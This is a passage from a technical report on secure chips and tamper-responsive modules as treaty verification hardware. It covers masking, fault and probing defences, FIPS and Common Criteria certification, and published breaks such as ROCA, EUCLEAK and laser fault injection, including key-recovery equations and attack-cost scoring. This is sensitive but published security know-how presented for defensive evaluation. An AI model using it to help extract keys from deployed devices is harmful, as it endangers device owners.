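The engines take up little of the layout. The AES, SHA-256 and SHA-3 engines each cover at most 3.9 per cent of OpenTitan's area, and the new copying unit and buffer together cover less than 5 per cent. The memory that stands in for flash, together with its controller, covers about 35 per cent. The comparison with a product is imperfect because the team left out the tamper sensors and the new buffer does not scramble its contents as OpenTitan's other memories do.

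Even with these improvements, Earl Grey would be poorly suited to bulk data because its ports are slow. Its full-speed USB port carries 12 megabits a second, so a gigabyte would take at least 11 minutes to arrive, while the SHA-256 engine could hash it in 12.5 seconds.

### What protection costs

Some of the slowness comes from masking, a security measure that splits each secret value into random shares and so makes the circuit do more work for the same result. AES-256 has 14 rounds, so OpenTitan's 72 cycles per block amount to about five cycles a round. An unmasked circuit of similar layout can finish a round in one cycle. The difference comes mainly from the S-box, a step that replaces each byte with another according to a fixed rule. Because of how this rule mixes the bits, the circuit cannot apply it to each share separately and has to combine the shares in stages, with fresh random bits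 each time.

The factor of about five hardly matters in Parisi and colleagues' test, because moving data from main memory and back takes at least 14 of the measured 16.2 cycles per byte. An infinitely fast AES engine would save only about 14 per cent. Masking starts to limit the speed only after a designer speeds up the data path.

Hashing avoids most of this overhead because a plain SHA-256 digest uses no secret key that would need masking. The hash engine still needs protection against faults.

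The usual protection against faults is to do the work twice and compare the results. OpenTitan has two copies of its processor that execute the same instructions, and it raises an alarm if their results differ. This roughly doubles the processor's area and power but does not slow it down. A designer who cannot spare the area can repeat the calculation instead, which doubles the time. Signatures can be checked with less work by verifying each one before releasing it. On the P71D321, a P-256 signature takes 33 milliseconds and a verification takes 31, so even this check would nearly halve the signing rate unless the 33 milliseconds already include it.

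OpenTitan also inserts dummy instructions at random and varies the length of its clock cycles, which makes it harder for an attacker to line up measurements. The dummy instructions take up processor time. The irregular clock slows the chip less, but even its shortest cycle must be long enough for the circuit to work, so the average cycle is longer than it needs to be.

Power probably limits cards more than any of these measures do. The smart card standard allows a chip that runs on 1.8 volts to draw at most 30 milliamperes, or 54 milliwatts, and a contactless card gets all its power from what its antenna collects from the reader. Logic uses power in proportion to its clock frequency, so a designer with a few tens of milliwatts can't simply raise the clock or add engines. Typical cards run at 20 to 50 MHz, according to Svenda and colleagues. A module in a data centre could draw several watts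 from the mains, about a hundred times as much as a card.

Svenda and colleagues note in the smart card study that faster computation may come from a less secure implementation, so the fastest card in a benchmark is not necessarily the best engineered.

### Post-quantum signatures and key exchange

A treaty might last for decades, and a quantum computer able to break elliptic curves would let its owner forge the signatures of a module that relied on them. The replacements are ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange, in which two devices agree on a shared secret key. Secure elements with these algorithms have started to pass certification.

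In 2025 the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI certified MultiApp 5.2 Premium PQC, a smart card from the French company Thales, according to Biometric Update's *Thales receives security certification for ‘quantum-resistant’ smartcard*. The certificate is at level EAL6+ of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products whose highest level is EAL7. The card's signature algorithm is ML-DSA-65, the middle of three strengths, according to ABI Research's *Thales’ MultiApp 5.2 Premium PQC Smartcard Marks a Significant Step Forward*. Sec-certs, a database of public certification documents, lists two more French certificates, both from 2026, as active. The February certificate covers signature software on the Thales card, and the April certificate covers STMicroelectronics' post-quantum library on two chips of the ST33K family.

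These certificates cover security, and none seems to have come with independent timings. Masaryk University's table has no column for ML-DSA or ML-KEM. Unprotected ML-DSA-65 software on a common 32-bit microcontroller core averages several million cycles per signature, or more than 100 milliseconds at 50 MHz. Masked software takes several times longer. That would be slow compared with the P71D321's 33 milliseconds for P-256, but usable for a device that signs once a second.

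Stoltz, Soumhi and colleagues at NXP are more pessimistic. They write in *The future of secure elements* that existing cryptographic engines cannot run post-quantum algorithms effectively, and that current chips are unlikely to run them at acceptable speed "or even at all". The certified products from Thales and STMicroelectronics show that at least some chips can run them. NXP is developing new chips with post-quantum engines and would benefit if customers waited for them, but its technical reasons are sound, and simple arithmetic supports them.

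Working memory is the tightest constraint. ML-DSA-65 uses a matrix of 30 polynomials with 256 coefficients each. At 4 bytes per coefficient, the matrix takes up about 31 kilobytes, but the Java Cards in the Masaryk study typically have less than 10 kilobytes of working memory. A chip can avoid storing the matrix by recomputing each part from a short seed, but this takes a lot of extra hashing with functions from the SHA-3 family. None of the cards that Svenda and colleagues had tested by 2022 offered SHA-3 to programs. OpenTitan has a hardware engine for SHA-3 and can already check its start-up software with SPHINCS+, a post-quantum signature method built entirely from hashing.

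Post-quantum algorithms also make transfers slower. An ML-DSA-65 signature is 3,309 bytes, which takes 62 milliseconds to leave the card at 424 kilobits a second. That is almost twice as long as the P71D321 needs to compute a P-256 signature. In an ML-KEM-768 key exchange, the two devices send each other 2,272 bytes in total, which takes 43 milliseconds on the same link. Either transfer takes less than a millisecond on a TPM's 33 MHz bus, so the longer messages mainly slow down contactless cards.

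ML-DSA signing time also varies from one signature to the next. The signer computes a candidate signature, checks whether it would reveal anything about the private key, and starts again if it would. PQShield, which sells post-quantum designs, warns in *Benchmarking ML-DSA* (2026) that one signature can take up to 20 times as long as the average. In a related paper, *Apples, Oranges, and Signatures*, Riou, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that existing ML-DSA benchmarks are often misleading or impossible to compare. A single speed figure from a chip maker is therefore hard to trust unless the maker states how many signatures it averaged.

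For ML-DSA-65 the expected number of attempts is about 5.1, so each attempt succeeds with a probability of about 0.196. The chance of needing more than n attempts is

(1 − 0.196)ⁿ

With n = 20, about four times the average, the probability is 1.3 per cent. With n = 102, 20 times the average, it is about one in five billion, so PQShield's extreme case is possible but very rare. A module that signed once a second would have a fourfold delay about every 80 seconds and would have to hold the waiting digests in memory until the signature was ready.

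## How do they resist physical attack?

An attacker with physical access to a secure chip can observe it while it works, disturb it to cause an error they can exploit, or open it and reach the circuit directly. Observing needs the least equipment and leaves the chip intact. Opening a chip takes a laboratory and usually several spare copies to practise on. Each kind of attack calls for different defences. Designers can build all the usual defences at 130 nm, although an older node makes some attacks easier.

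### Observing the chip

A transistor draws current when it switches, so a chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is handling. In Cambou's example, reading a 0 from flash memory draws a different current from reading a 1. A magnetic sensor above the chip can pick up the same difference in the wires between memory and processor. The time an operation takes can also depend on a key, but designers can remove that leak by making each instruction's duration independent of the data. OpenTitan's processor has a mode that does this. Power and electromagnetic leaks are much harder to remove, so designers try to make them uninformative.

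The main method is masking. Suppose the secret is a single bit, s. The chip draws a random bit r and stores two shares:

A = r and B = s ⊕ r

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. The secret is A ⊕ B, but the chip never computes that value. It draws a new r each time it uses the secret, so the shares vary:

- If the secret is 0, the shares are 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, equally often.
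- If the secret is 1, the shares are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, equally often.

Each share is 1 half the time whatever the secret bit is, so an attacker who measures only one share learns nothing about the secret, no matter how many measurements they take. The number of ones in the two shares averages 1 whether the secret is 0 or 1, but it is always 0 or 2 if the secret is 0 and always 1 if the secret is 1. An attacker who measures both shares together can therefore recover the secret from how much the total varies.

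Noise makes the variation hard to see. Suppose each measurement gives the number of ones plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. To separate the two possible secrets by k standard errors, the attacker needs roughly this many measurements:

- without masking: k²σ²
- with two shares: 2k²σ⁴

For k = 6 and σ = 10, an attacker needs 3,600 measurements without masking and 720,000 with two-share masking. A third share would raise the number to around 100 million. If σ is only 1, two shares multiply the attacker's work by only two to six, so masking does little on a chip that leaks clearly. This is one reason OpenTitan also uses dummy instructions and an irregular clock.

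Attackers of real chips can do better than in this model because one recording captures many bits that depend on the same key. The model still shows why a treaty verification module should change its signing key often. If the module signed once a second with the same key, the host state would have 720,000 measurements after a little over eight days. If the key changed every day, the host would get at most 86,400 measurements per key, and the long-term key that signs each new key would be used only once a day.

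The S-box slows masked AES down because it multiplies secret bits. The XOR of two masked bits is easy because the circuit can handle each share separately. The product of two masked bits, a and b, expands into four terms:

(a₀ ⊕ a₁)(b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ ⊕ a₁b₀ ⊕ a₁b₁

The two middle terms mix shares that the circuit has to keep apart, so it adds a fresh random bit to them and stores the results briefly before combining them. Without the pause, signals that arrive at slightly different times could briefly expose the secret. lowRISC's *Security IP*, a catalogue from the company behind much of OpenTitan, lists this technique for AES and SHA-3 engines that ship in commercial chips. Both engines use first-order masking, which protects against an attacker who looks at one value at a time but not against one who combines several. The masking slows the SHA-3 engine to about 40 per cent of its unmasked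 speed.

### Disturbing the chip

A brief drop in supply voltage, an irregular clock pulse or a flash of light can make a circuit settle on a wrong value. The processor may then skip the instruction that checks whether a command is allowed. Errors in the cryptography can be worse, because with the usual fast method for RSA signatures, a single faulty signature can be enough for an attacker to calculate the private key.

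Secure chips carry sensors for voltage, temperature, light and clock frequency, and stop working when a reading leaves the normal range. These sensors are good at detecting disturbances that affect the whole chip. But a focused laser may hit only a few transistors and miss every light sensor, so the chip also has to check its own results.

OpenTitan uses paired processors and compares them to detect faults. Designers often run the second processor a few clock cycles behind the first, so a single pulse hits the two at different steps and the attacker needs two matching faults. IBM's 4770 HSM has two pairs of processors and compares the processors in each pair on every clock cycle. IBM lists this as a reliability feature, but the comparison catches deliberate faults as well as random hardware errors.

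Copying every memory would double the storage, so designers add check bits instead. One parity bit per word detects any single flipped bit but misses two. Seven check bits on a 32-bit word can detect any one, two or three flipped bits, and take 22 per cent more storage.

The designer also has to decide what an alarm should do. If the chip only restarts, an attacker can try again thousands of times. If the chip erases its keys, an electrical fault in the building could destroy a working module. One compromise is to count alarms and lock the chip after a set number. Another is to use spare hardware so that the chip can keep working. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a series on adding compliance checks to AI chips, suggest running the same instructions on three processors and accepting the result that at least two of them produce.

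### Opening the chip

An attacker who removes the package can photograph the circuit, touch its wires with fine probes or read stored charge with an electron microscope. An active shield, which is a mesh of wires in one of the top metal layers, protects against probing. The chip sends signals through the mesh and checks that they arrive unchanged at the other end, so a cut or a short circuit raises an alarm. The signals have to change unpredictably, since otherwise an attacker could replace a cut wire with a fixed voltage. If the wires are one micrometre apart, a mesh over a chip of 2 by 2 millimetres contains four metres of wire.

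A mesh protects only the front of the chip. The back is bare silicon, which infrared light passes through, so designers have to rely on light sensors, duplicated computation and scrambled data to resist attacks from that side.

The shield also works only while the chip has power. A bank card has no battery, so it cannot detect an attacker who opens it while it is off, and its stored data must be useless to anyone who reads it directly. OpenTitan scrambles its fixed program memory, working memory, flash and permanent settings. Chips can also scramble the data on their internal wires, so a probe on one wire picks up bits that look random.

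Even if a chip scrambles its data, an electron microscope can reveal how often a flash cell has been rewritten, according to Cambou, and keys may stand out because chips rewrite them less often than other data. Cambou, who argues for replacing flash with resistive memory, adds that an attacker can stop flash from erasing itself in defence by holding the supply voltage low. Resistive memory erases within nanoseconds at low voltage.

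The scrambling key can come from a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives a key from random manufacturing differences, such as whether each memory cell tends to start as 0 or 1. The chip then does not store the key while the power is off. But Petrie and Aarne point out that the key still passes through wires and registers each time the chip recreates it, and an attacker could try to read it there.

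Scattering the logic makes it harder to know where to probe. Layout software can mix the gates of the processor, the cryptographic engines and the control circuits so that no region of the chip corresponds to one function, though memories still show up as regular rectangles. Scattering slows an attacker down, but one with good enough images can trace the connections and work out the circuit. Scattering also makes it harder for a treaty inspector to compare the chip with its published design.

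### What an older node changes

None of these defences needs a process newer than 130 nm, but a newer one would help some of them more than others.

| Defence | What it needs from the process | What a newer node would change |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | ordinary logic and random bits | less area, weaker signals for the attacker |
| Duplicated computation | ordinary logic | less area |
| Voltage, light and temperature sensors | analogue transistors | very little |
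| Active shield | a spare metal layer | more layers, often finer wires |
| Scrambled memory and buses | ordinary logic | less area |
| Scattered logic | automatic layout | more gates for the attacker to search |

A treaty module has room for the extra area that circuits take up at an older node. One gate equivalent takes about 5 square micrometres at 130 nm and about 0.7 at 40 nm. If a masked AES engine needs 100,000 gate equivalents, it covers 0.5 square millimetres at 130 nm and 0.07 at 40 nm. The 130 nm engine would take up an eighth of a 4 square millimetre card chip, which is a real cost in a product that sells for less than a dollar, but only 2 per cent of a 25 square millimetre module chip.

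The larger disadvantage is that some attacks get easier, because the higher switching energy at 130 nm makes the signal stand out more from the noise of the attacker's equipment. Noise from the chip's other circuits grows along with the signal, which limits the attacker's gain. A designer can also respond by splitting each secret value into three shares instead of two.

An attacker using a laser also has more control over which transistor to disturb on an older chip. The infrared light that passes through silicon has a wavelength of about one micrometre, and a laser spot can't be much narrower than that. A round spot of that width covers about a sixth of a simple gate at 130 nm but a whole gate at 40 nm.

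Wider wires are easier to photograph and probe, which supports NXP's claim that a smaller node makes reverse engineering harder. But a newer node does not prevent reverse engineering, since commercial laboratories routinely analyse chips made on the latest processes. For a state with such a laboratory, the choice between 130 and 40 nm probably affects how long an attack takes more than whether it succeeds.

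### Enclosures that erase their keys

A hardware security module puts its main defence outside the chips, in a shell around the whole circuit. Three terms describe what such protection does:

- Tamper-resistant devices are hard to get into.
- Tamper-evident devices show afterwards that someone got in or tried to.
- Tamper-responsive devices detect the intrusion as it happens and act on it, usually by erasing their keys.

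A bank card chip is tamper-resistant, but it can respond to tampering only while it has power. The best HSMs have a battery, so they can respond at any time.

The US standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140, has four levels of physical protection. The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarises them roughly as follows:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | production-grade components |
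| 2 | evidence of tampering, opaque covering |
| 3 | strong enclosure or coating, detection and response at covers and doors |
| 4 | detection and response on all sides, protection against abnormal conditions and fault injection |

At Level 3, a maker can either build in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature or have a laboratory test how the module behaves under them. According to AMD's *Physical Security*, Level 4 requires the built-in protection, and the module should respond to tampering by immediately erasing all unprotected secrets.

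A tamper-responsive shell works much like an active shield on a larger scale. Petrie and Aarne describe a conductor that winds around the enclosure, whose capacitance or resistance changes when a drill disturbs it. The detection circuit then erases the keys. They also discuss an enclosure that acts as a physically unclonable function, so damage to the wall destroys the key. This design needs no battery, but generating the key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in about a thousandth of that time.

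The module's shell can protect chips made on any node, since an attacker who can't get through it can't probe the chips or aim a laser at them. The attacker can still measure power consumption at the module's supply connection, so the chips also need masking or a well-filtered supply.

The drawback is that a sensitive module can destroy itself by accident. IBM states that, from the day of manufacture, the 4770 erases its secrets and becomes permanently inoperable when it detects tampering. Cold is one trigger, because working memory keeps its content longer after power loss at low temperatures, so a frozen module might not erase its secrets in time. IBM tells customers to store the card between 1 and 60 °C and operate it between 5 and 40 °C, and ships it in an insulated box with gel packs. Temperatures outside these limits can cause the sensors to disable the card permanently. Other makers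 choose a milder response. Thales' *Tamper Protection*, part of the manual for its Luna HSMs, describes a module that locks until an authorised person clears the alarm or resets it.

Under a treaty, permanent self-destruction gives the host state an easy way to disable a module, because it can let the module get too cold and call it an accident. The agreement would have to specify what happens when a module stops working. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device send a frequent "all OK" signal and that inspectors investigate any device that stops sending it.

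They also argue that tamper evidence is enough for verifying what happened, while guarantees about future use need a response that disables the hardware. A tamper-evident enclosure is simpler because it probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. But a broken seal can go unnoticed until the next inspection, and a host that had extracted the signing key could forge records in the meantime.

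Inspectors are more likely to catch a host that has to open many modules. If an inspection has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing tampering on any one module, the chance of catching a host that has opened 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent. If the host needs to open only one, the chance is just 10 per cent.

### The Level 4 devices

According to Petrie and Aarne, four devices with the highest FIPS 140 rating were on sale in April 2025, all from IBM or the US company Private Machines. They were certified under the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, and their certificates have since expired. All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to a historical list on 21 September 2026, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting. AMP's *FIPS 140-2 Expiration Date* notes that devices already in use remain usable, but the change affects which modules organisations can choose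 for new systems.

NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) certified the IBM 4770 at Level 4 until that September date, and IBM still offers the card as its latest HSM. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1* lists a certificate for Private Machines' ENFORCER R1 issued in May 2021, with an end date of 23 May 2026.

Makers are working on replacements under the current version, FIPS 140-3. The ENFORCER R2 was waiting for review in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025). In *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, Utimaco, a German HSM maker, says that Level 4 validation of its CSe-Series is in progress. Utimaco (2026) announced a FIPS 140-3 certificate for another model in May, but at Level 3. None of these makers seems to have announced completing Level 4 validation under FIPS 140-3, so there may currently be no device with an active Level 4 certificate.

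The makers reveal little about how their enclosures work. IBM says its sensors detect penetration, radiation and manipulation of power or temperature. *Anti-tamper System* (Sion, 2018), a patent application from Private Machines, claims a system with at least one enclosing layer, a tamper sensor and circuitry to erase the memory. These descriptions would fit almost any tamper-responsive module, and the details that determine how hard it is to get in, such as the spacing of the conductors, are not public. Petrie and Aarne attribute the lack of detail to a habit of relying on secrecy in hardware security.

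The certificates also don't establish resistance to side-channel attacks, which observe a device without breaking into it. IBM advertises side-channel protection for the 4770, but NIST's record marks "Mitigation of Other Attacks" as not applicable. FIPS 140-2 did not require tests of such non-invasive attacks, though FIPS 140-3 does at its higher levels, according to Encryption Consulting. IBM's protection may well be good, but the 4770's Level 4 rating is not evidence of that.

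Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the IBM or Private Machines devices on sale in 2025, although researchers did break an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne still think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they find it hard to estimate how much each device would cost to break.

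## What does a certificate prove, and how have certified chips failed?

Buyers can seldom inspect a secure chip's defences, so they rely on certificates. A bank card chip's certificate is evidence that a laboratory with inside knowledge of the chip attacked it for a few months and found no successful attack below a set level of difficulty. Several chips with such certificates have since failed. Most of the published failures came from cryptographic code, and researchers have not traced any of them to the process node.

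### One chip through an evaluation

Infineon's SLE78 is a 90 nm chip family for bank cards and identity documents. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024), a paper on a flaw in the chip, reconstructs the family's history from public certification records. The certificates follow Common Criteria, the standard used for most card chip certificates.

An evaluation starts with the security target, in which the maker describes the product, the threats it should withstand and the assurance level sought. Makers of card chips usually base it on a protection profile, a shared template for one type of product. European chip makers wrote the profile for card chips, BSI-CC-PP-0084, and Germany's cybersecurity agency BSI certified it in 2014. Its standard threats include probing, manipulation, induced malfunction, leakage, misuse of test functions and weak random numbers. It requires level EAL4 plus stricter requirements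 for attack testing (AVA_VAN.5) and for security at the sites where the chip is developed and made. The Trusted Computing Group's profile for TPMs sets attack testing one step lower, at AVA_VAN.4.

The maker can add claims to the template, for example about its cryptographic library, but the certificate covers only what is in the target. In July 2024, while Infineon was working on a fix for the flaw that Roche had reported, BSI issued an SLE78 certificate that no longer covered any of the cryptographic libraries. A buyer who read only the level on the certificate would have missed the change.

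The maker then hires an accredited laboratory and gives it design documents, source code and specially prepared chips. Herbst (2024), in lecture slides from Graz University of Technology, calls this white-box testing. In a black-box test, the evaluator knows only what a customer knows. Some of the prepared chips are "open samples", on which the laboratory can run its own programs and bypass some of the countermeasures. It can look for weak spots on these samples and then attack the same spots on the real product.

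Testing a new chip from scratch should take only about three person-months, according to *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The laboratory reports to a certification body, such as BSI or France's ANSSI, which settles any dispute between the laboratory and the chip's maker and issues the certificate.

A chip needs an operating system and an application before it can serve as a bank card or passport. Other companies usually add these and reuse the chip's certificate through a composite evaluation. The laboratory spends one to three person-months testing the new software and how it uses the chip, and under ENISA's rules it should not repeat the chip's own evaluation. In 2018, for example, the Chinese company Feitian obtained an EAL5+ certificate for a Java Card system that ran on an SLE78 with Infineon's library.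 Reuse saves a lot of work, but a flaw in the library passes into every product built on it.

### What the grades measure

An EAL is a package of requirements on design documents, development practices, functional tests and attack testing. Only the AVA_VAN component sets how strong an attacker the product must withstand. The standard EAL5 package contains AVA_VAN.4 and the EAL6 package contains AVA_VAN.5. A plus sign means the maker met a requirement stricter than those in the package, and for card chips at EAL5+ this is normally AVA_VAN.5.

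A chip at EAL5+ with AVA_VAN.5 therefore has to withstand the same attacker as a chip at EAL6+. For EAL6+, the maker also has to supply a formal model of the chip's security rules, describe its design more rigorously and control its development more tightly, which may prevent some mistakes.

### How evaluators score an attack

A chip can pass even if the laboratory finds a working attack, as long as the attack is difficult enough. Evaluators score the effort of developing and demonstrating the attack (identification) and the effort of repeating it on another chip with written instructions (exploitation), then add the two scores. The table gives the range for each factor.

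| Factor | Least demanding | Most demanding | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | under an hour | over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | layman | experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the chip | public | restricted to a few people at the maker | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Samples | fewer than 10 | more than 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | none | several kinds of bespoke equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 |
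| Open samples | not needed | never leave the maker | 0–9 | not allowed |

These figures come from ENISA's February 2025 draft. The final text has applied since December 2025, according to ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024). A total of 16 to 20 means the chip resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 enhanced-basic and 25 to 30 moderate, according to slides by GlobalPlatform (2026). A total of 31 or more is rated high. A chip passes AVA_VAN.5 only if every known attack on it scores at least 31. For AVA_VAN.4 the minimum is 25.

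The scale was designed with criminals in mind, so a passing score can be within easy reach of a state. Suppose the easiest attack on a chip takes experts from several fields two months to develop, using a machine that costs more than €200,000. One expert with the same machine then needs three weeks for each further chip. If the design is public and the attack uses fewer than ten samples, the points for time, expertise, knowledge, samples and equipment are:

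- identification: 5 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 5 = 17
- exploitation: 6 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 6 = 16
- total: 33

The chip would pass the highest level of attack testing, but a government that wanted to forge a treaty module's records could pay for this attack out of a small research budget.

Keeping a chip's design secret also raises its score. Suppose an expert needs more than a month to develop a different attack, using equipment that costs between €10,000 and €200,000 and design information that the maker guards closely. Identification scores 5 + 5 + 6 + 0 + 3 = 19. If another expert can repeat the attack within a week, exploitation scores 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 12. The total is 31, so the chip passes. If the maker published the design, the chip would lose the six points for knowledge and fail with 25. Parties to a treaty would probably want to read the module's design, so the module would have to pass without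 points for secrecy.

Two of ENISA's rules bear directly on how to build a treaty module. An attack gets no exploitation points if it reveals a master key that all copies share, so each module should have its own key. The other rule concerns small production runs. For a run of n chips, the identification phase counts as impractical if it needs at least this many samples, up to a limit of 2,000:

n / (1 + (log₁₀ n)²)

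For 1,000 modules, that is 100 samples. The rule assumes that an attacker has trouble getting copies, but a host state might have several hundred modules in its own data centres.

### FIPS 140-3 and the European scheme

Under FIPS 140-3, which the United States and Canada use to validate cryptographic modules, the laboratory checks a module against a published list of requirements for its level, including the enclosure requirements described earlier, rather than searching freely for attacks and scoring them. It also checks that the algorithms give correct results, but a chip that computes correctly can still leak its key. FIPS 140-3 introduced side-channel tests, but NIST's first guidance on them, issued in 2020, approved no specific measurements. A buyer therefore has to check whether the laboratory ran any side-channel tests.

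A treaty module could combine the two kinds of certificate by putting a chip that had passed AVA_VAN.5 inside a FIPS Level 4 enclosure. Common Criteria laboratories can also evaluate whole enclosures, and in Europe they score attacks on them under a separate document, ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023).

In Europe, Common Criteria certification is moving to a single EU scheme, EUCC, which has applied since February 2025 and replaces national schemes that recognised one another's certificates. EUCC has two levels, "substantial" and "high", and products rated AVA_VAN.3 or above fall under "high". Certificates normally last no more than five years. Thales' undated notice *Introducing EUCC* reports the first two certificates.

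The Commission adopted a second amendment on 8 December 2025, according to ENISA's *EUCC Certification Scheme*. The amendment covers, among other things, certifying product series and maintaining certificates after a product changes. A draft revised five technical documents, including the attack-scoring rules for smart cards, and added five more, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Draft Commission Implementing Regulation Amending Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482*.

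In January 2026 the Commission also proposed replacing the law that EUCC rests on. Under the proposal, certification schemes would cover only technical risks and would remain voluntary unless EU or national law required them, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). A certificate limited to technical risks would not show a treaty party whether the chip maker's government could pressure the maker.

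### Flaws in cryptographic code

The costliest failure so far needed no contact with a chip at all. In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues published *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, a paper on a flaw now known as ROCA. Infineon's library built the primes for RSA keys with a shortcut that made them far less random than they should have been. Anyone with the public key could test whether it was affected and, for common key lengths, calculate the private key. For 2048-bit keys this took at most about 100 years of computing on one processor core. At five cents per core-hour, that is

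100 × 8,760 hours × $0.05 ≈ $44,000

and about half as much on average, spread over as many processors as the attacker cared to rent. The flawed code dated from 2012 or earlier and was in devices certified under both Common Criteria, at EAL5+, and FIPS 140-2. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards and moved the cards to elliptic-curve keys. Infineon corrected the library, and computer makers distributed new TPM firmware.

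The other failures of this kind concern elliptic-curve signatures. For each signature the chip draws a fresh secret number k, the nonce, derives a public value r from it and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod N

Here h is the digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a fixed public number. The signature consists of r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation and obtain the private key:

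d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod N

An attacker who collects many signatures may be able to recover the private key from a few bits of information about each nonce, so the nonce needs as much protection as the key itself.

In the autumn of 2019, two research groups reported the same basic mistake, a signing time that depended on the length of the nonce. Jancar, Sedlacek and colleagues found it in a smart card with an Atmel AT90SC chip, which was certified under FIPS 140-2, and recovered a 256-bit key from about 2,100 signatures (*Minerva*, 2020). Several software libraries for ordinary computers had the same flaw, and their maintainers fixed it.

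*TPM-FAIL*, by Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, reported similar timing differences in an STMicroelectronics TPM with an EAL4+ certificate and in Intel's firmware TPM. The researchers needed fewer than 40,000 signatures to recover a private key from the STMicroelectronics chip and about 1,300 for Intel's TPM. They also attacked a server over a network. Both companies issued firmware updates.

In 2021, Roche and colleagues at the French security company NinjaLab broke an older NXP chip family, the P5x, which was used in Google's Titan security key, a small device for logging in to websites. The attacker needed about ten hours with the key to measure its electromagnetic emissions, then about six hours of computing. The family had last been certified in 2015, according to Roche's later conference slides.

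EUCLEAK, which Roche published in September 2024, needed only a few minutes of measurements. Infineon's library computed k⁻¹ with the extended Euclidean algorithm, whose steps vary in duration with the numbers involved. The library multiplied k by a random mask to hide it, but the mask was only 32 bits long, so a computer can try all 4.3 billion possible values.

Roche demonstrated the complete attack on the Feitian card and on a YubiKey 5Ci, a login key from the company Yubico. His measuring equipment, including the computer, cost about €10,000. For the YubiKey he also used an oscilloscope that cost about €30,000 more, though he believes it was unnecessary. Computing the key took about 24 hours, and the research behind the attack had taken two years.

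The flaw had been in Infineon's chips for 14 years. Roche counted 77 certification reports for chips with the vulnerable library, all at AVA_VAN.5 or, for TPMs, AVA_VAN.4. If each evaluation had included only one person-month of testing, the total would exceed six person-years. Laboratories had the source code, so they could see how the mask worked, and they probably judged it sufficient, since Roche knows of no earlier side-channel attack on this form of the algorithm.

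Scoring the attack on ENISA's scale shows how far it fell below the required level. The points for time, expertise, knowledge, samples and equipment are roughly:

- identification: 6 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 14
- exploitation: 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 9
- total: 23

Evaluators might rate the expertise higher, at 7 and 4 points, but the total would be 27, below the 31 that AVA_VAN.5 requires. An evaluator who knew of the attack should have refused the certificate.

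To fix the flaw, Infineon made the mask as long as the nonce, and it had tested the new code by late July 2024. Most chips in use cannot receive the new library. Yubico had switched to a different library in May 2024, but owners cannot update the firmware of keys already sold. Yubico's small hardware security module, the YubiHSM 2, was also affected, according to GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024), an entry in a public vulnerability database. Roche still advises people to keep using affected keys, because a login key with this flaw is safer than none.

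### Attacks on the hardware

In February 2010, the American engineer Christopher Tarnovsky showed that he had read the secrets out of a chip from Infineon's SLE66 family, which had certificates at EAL5+. He dissolved the package, got past the protective mesh and tapped the chip's internal wires with fine needles. Press reports at the time said the attack took him about six months to develop. Infineon replied that it had known such attacks were possible but considered them too difficult to threaten many users. Its newer SLE78 line, which it was already introducing, encrypts data even inside the processor to counter such probing.

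Microchip made a series of partial repairs to its ATECC family of inexpensive secure elements after laser attacks. The security team of Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency wallets, broke one model with a single laser fault in 2020 and its successor with two faults in 2021 (Hériveaux, 2022, *Triple Exploit Chain with Laser Fault Injection on a Secure Element*). Microchip responded with another revision, in which Hériveaux found three more vulnerabilities. All the revisions used the same silicon and differed only in their built-in program. Hériveaux identifies the chip's rewritable memory as the weak point, so changing the program could make the attacks harder but could not remove the cause.

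The same team has since tested TROPIC01, a secure element from the Czech company Tropic Square. The company publishes most of the design, so the chip is a good test of whether openness helps, though the laser detectors and part of the start-up code are still secret. In Ledger Donjon's *Laser Fault Injection on the TROPIC01 Open-Source Secure Element*, the team reports that it started work in December 2025 and, about five weeks later, used a laser to make the chip accept and run software that the maker had not signed. The start-up code decided only once whether a signature was valid, although the chip's own signing routine makes a similar comparison twice. The attack also worked with the laser detectors switched on.

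Controlling the processor did not give the team access to the chip's best-protected secrets, which sit behind a separate hardware barrier. The team tried for a month to get past the barrier and failed. Tropic Square's engineers then found a way through and told the team that one existed, without describing it. Ledger's researchers later found one too. Tropic Square's *TROPIC01 Security Advisory* (2026) puts the cost of the equipment at more than €30,000 and withholds the technical details of this part of the attack until spring 2027.

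As an interim measure, the company switched off the mode in which the chip accepts new software. Ledger's team got around this as well, and the whole attack still took less than an hour. Tropic Square plans to deliver corrected chips in late 2026. Trezor, which uses TROPIC01 in its Safe 7 wallet, says that a firmware update cannot repair the devices already sold. The published code helped Ledger's team find the weak decision, and it also lets other researchers check the flaw and its consequences.

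### OpenTitan in the laboratory

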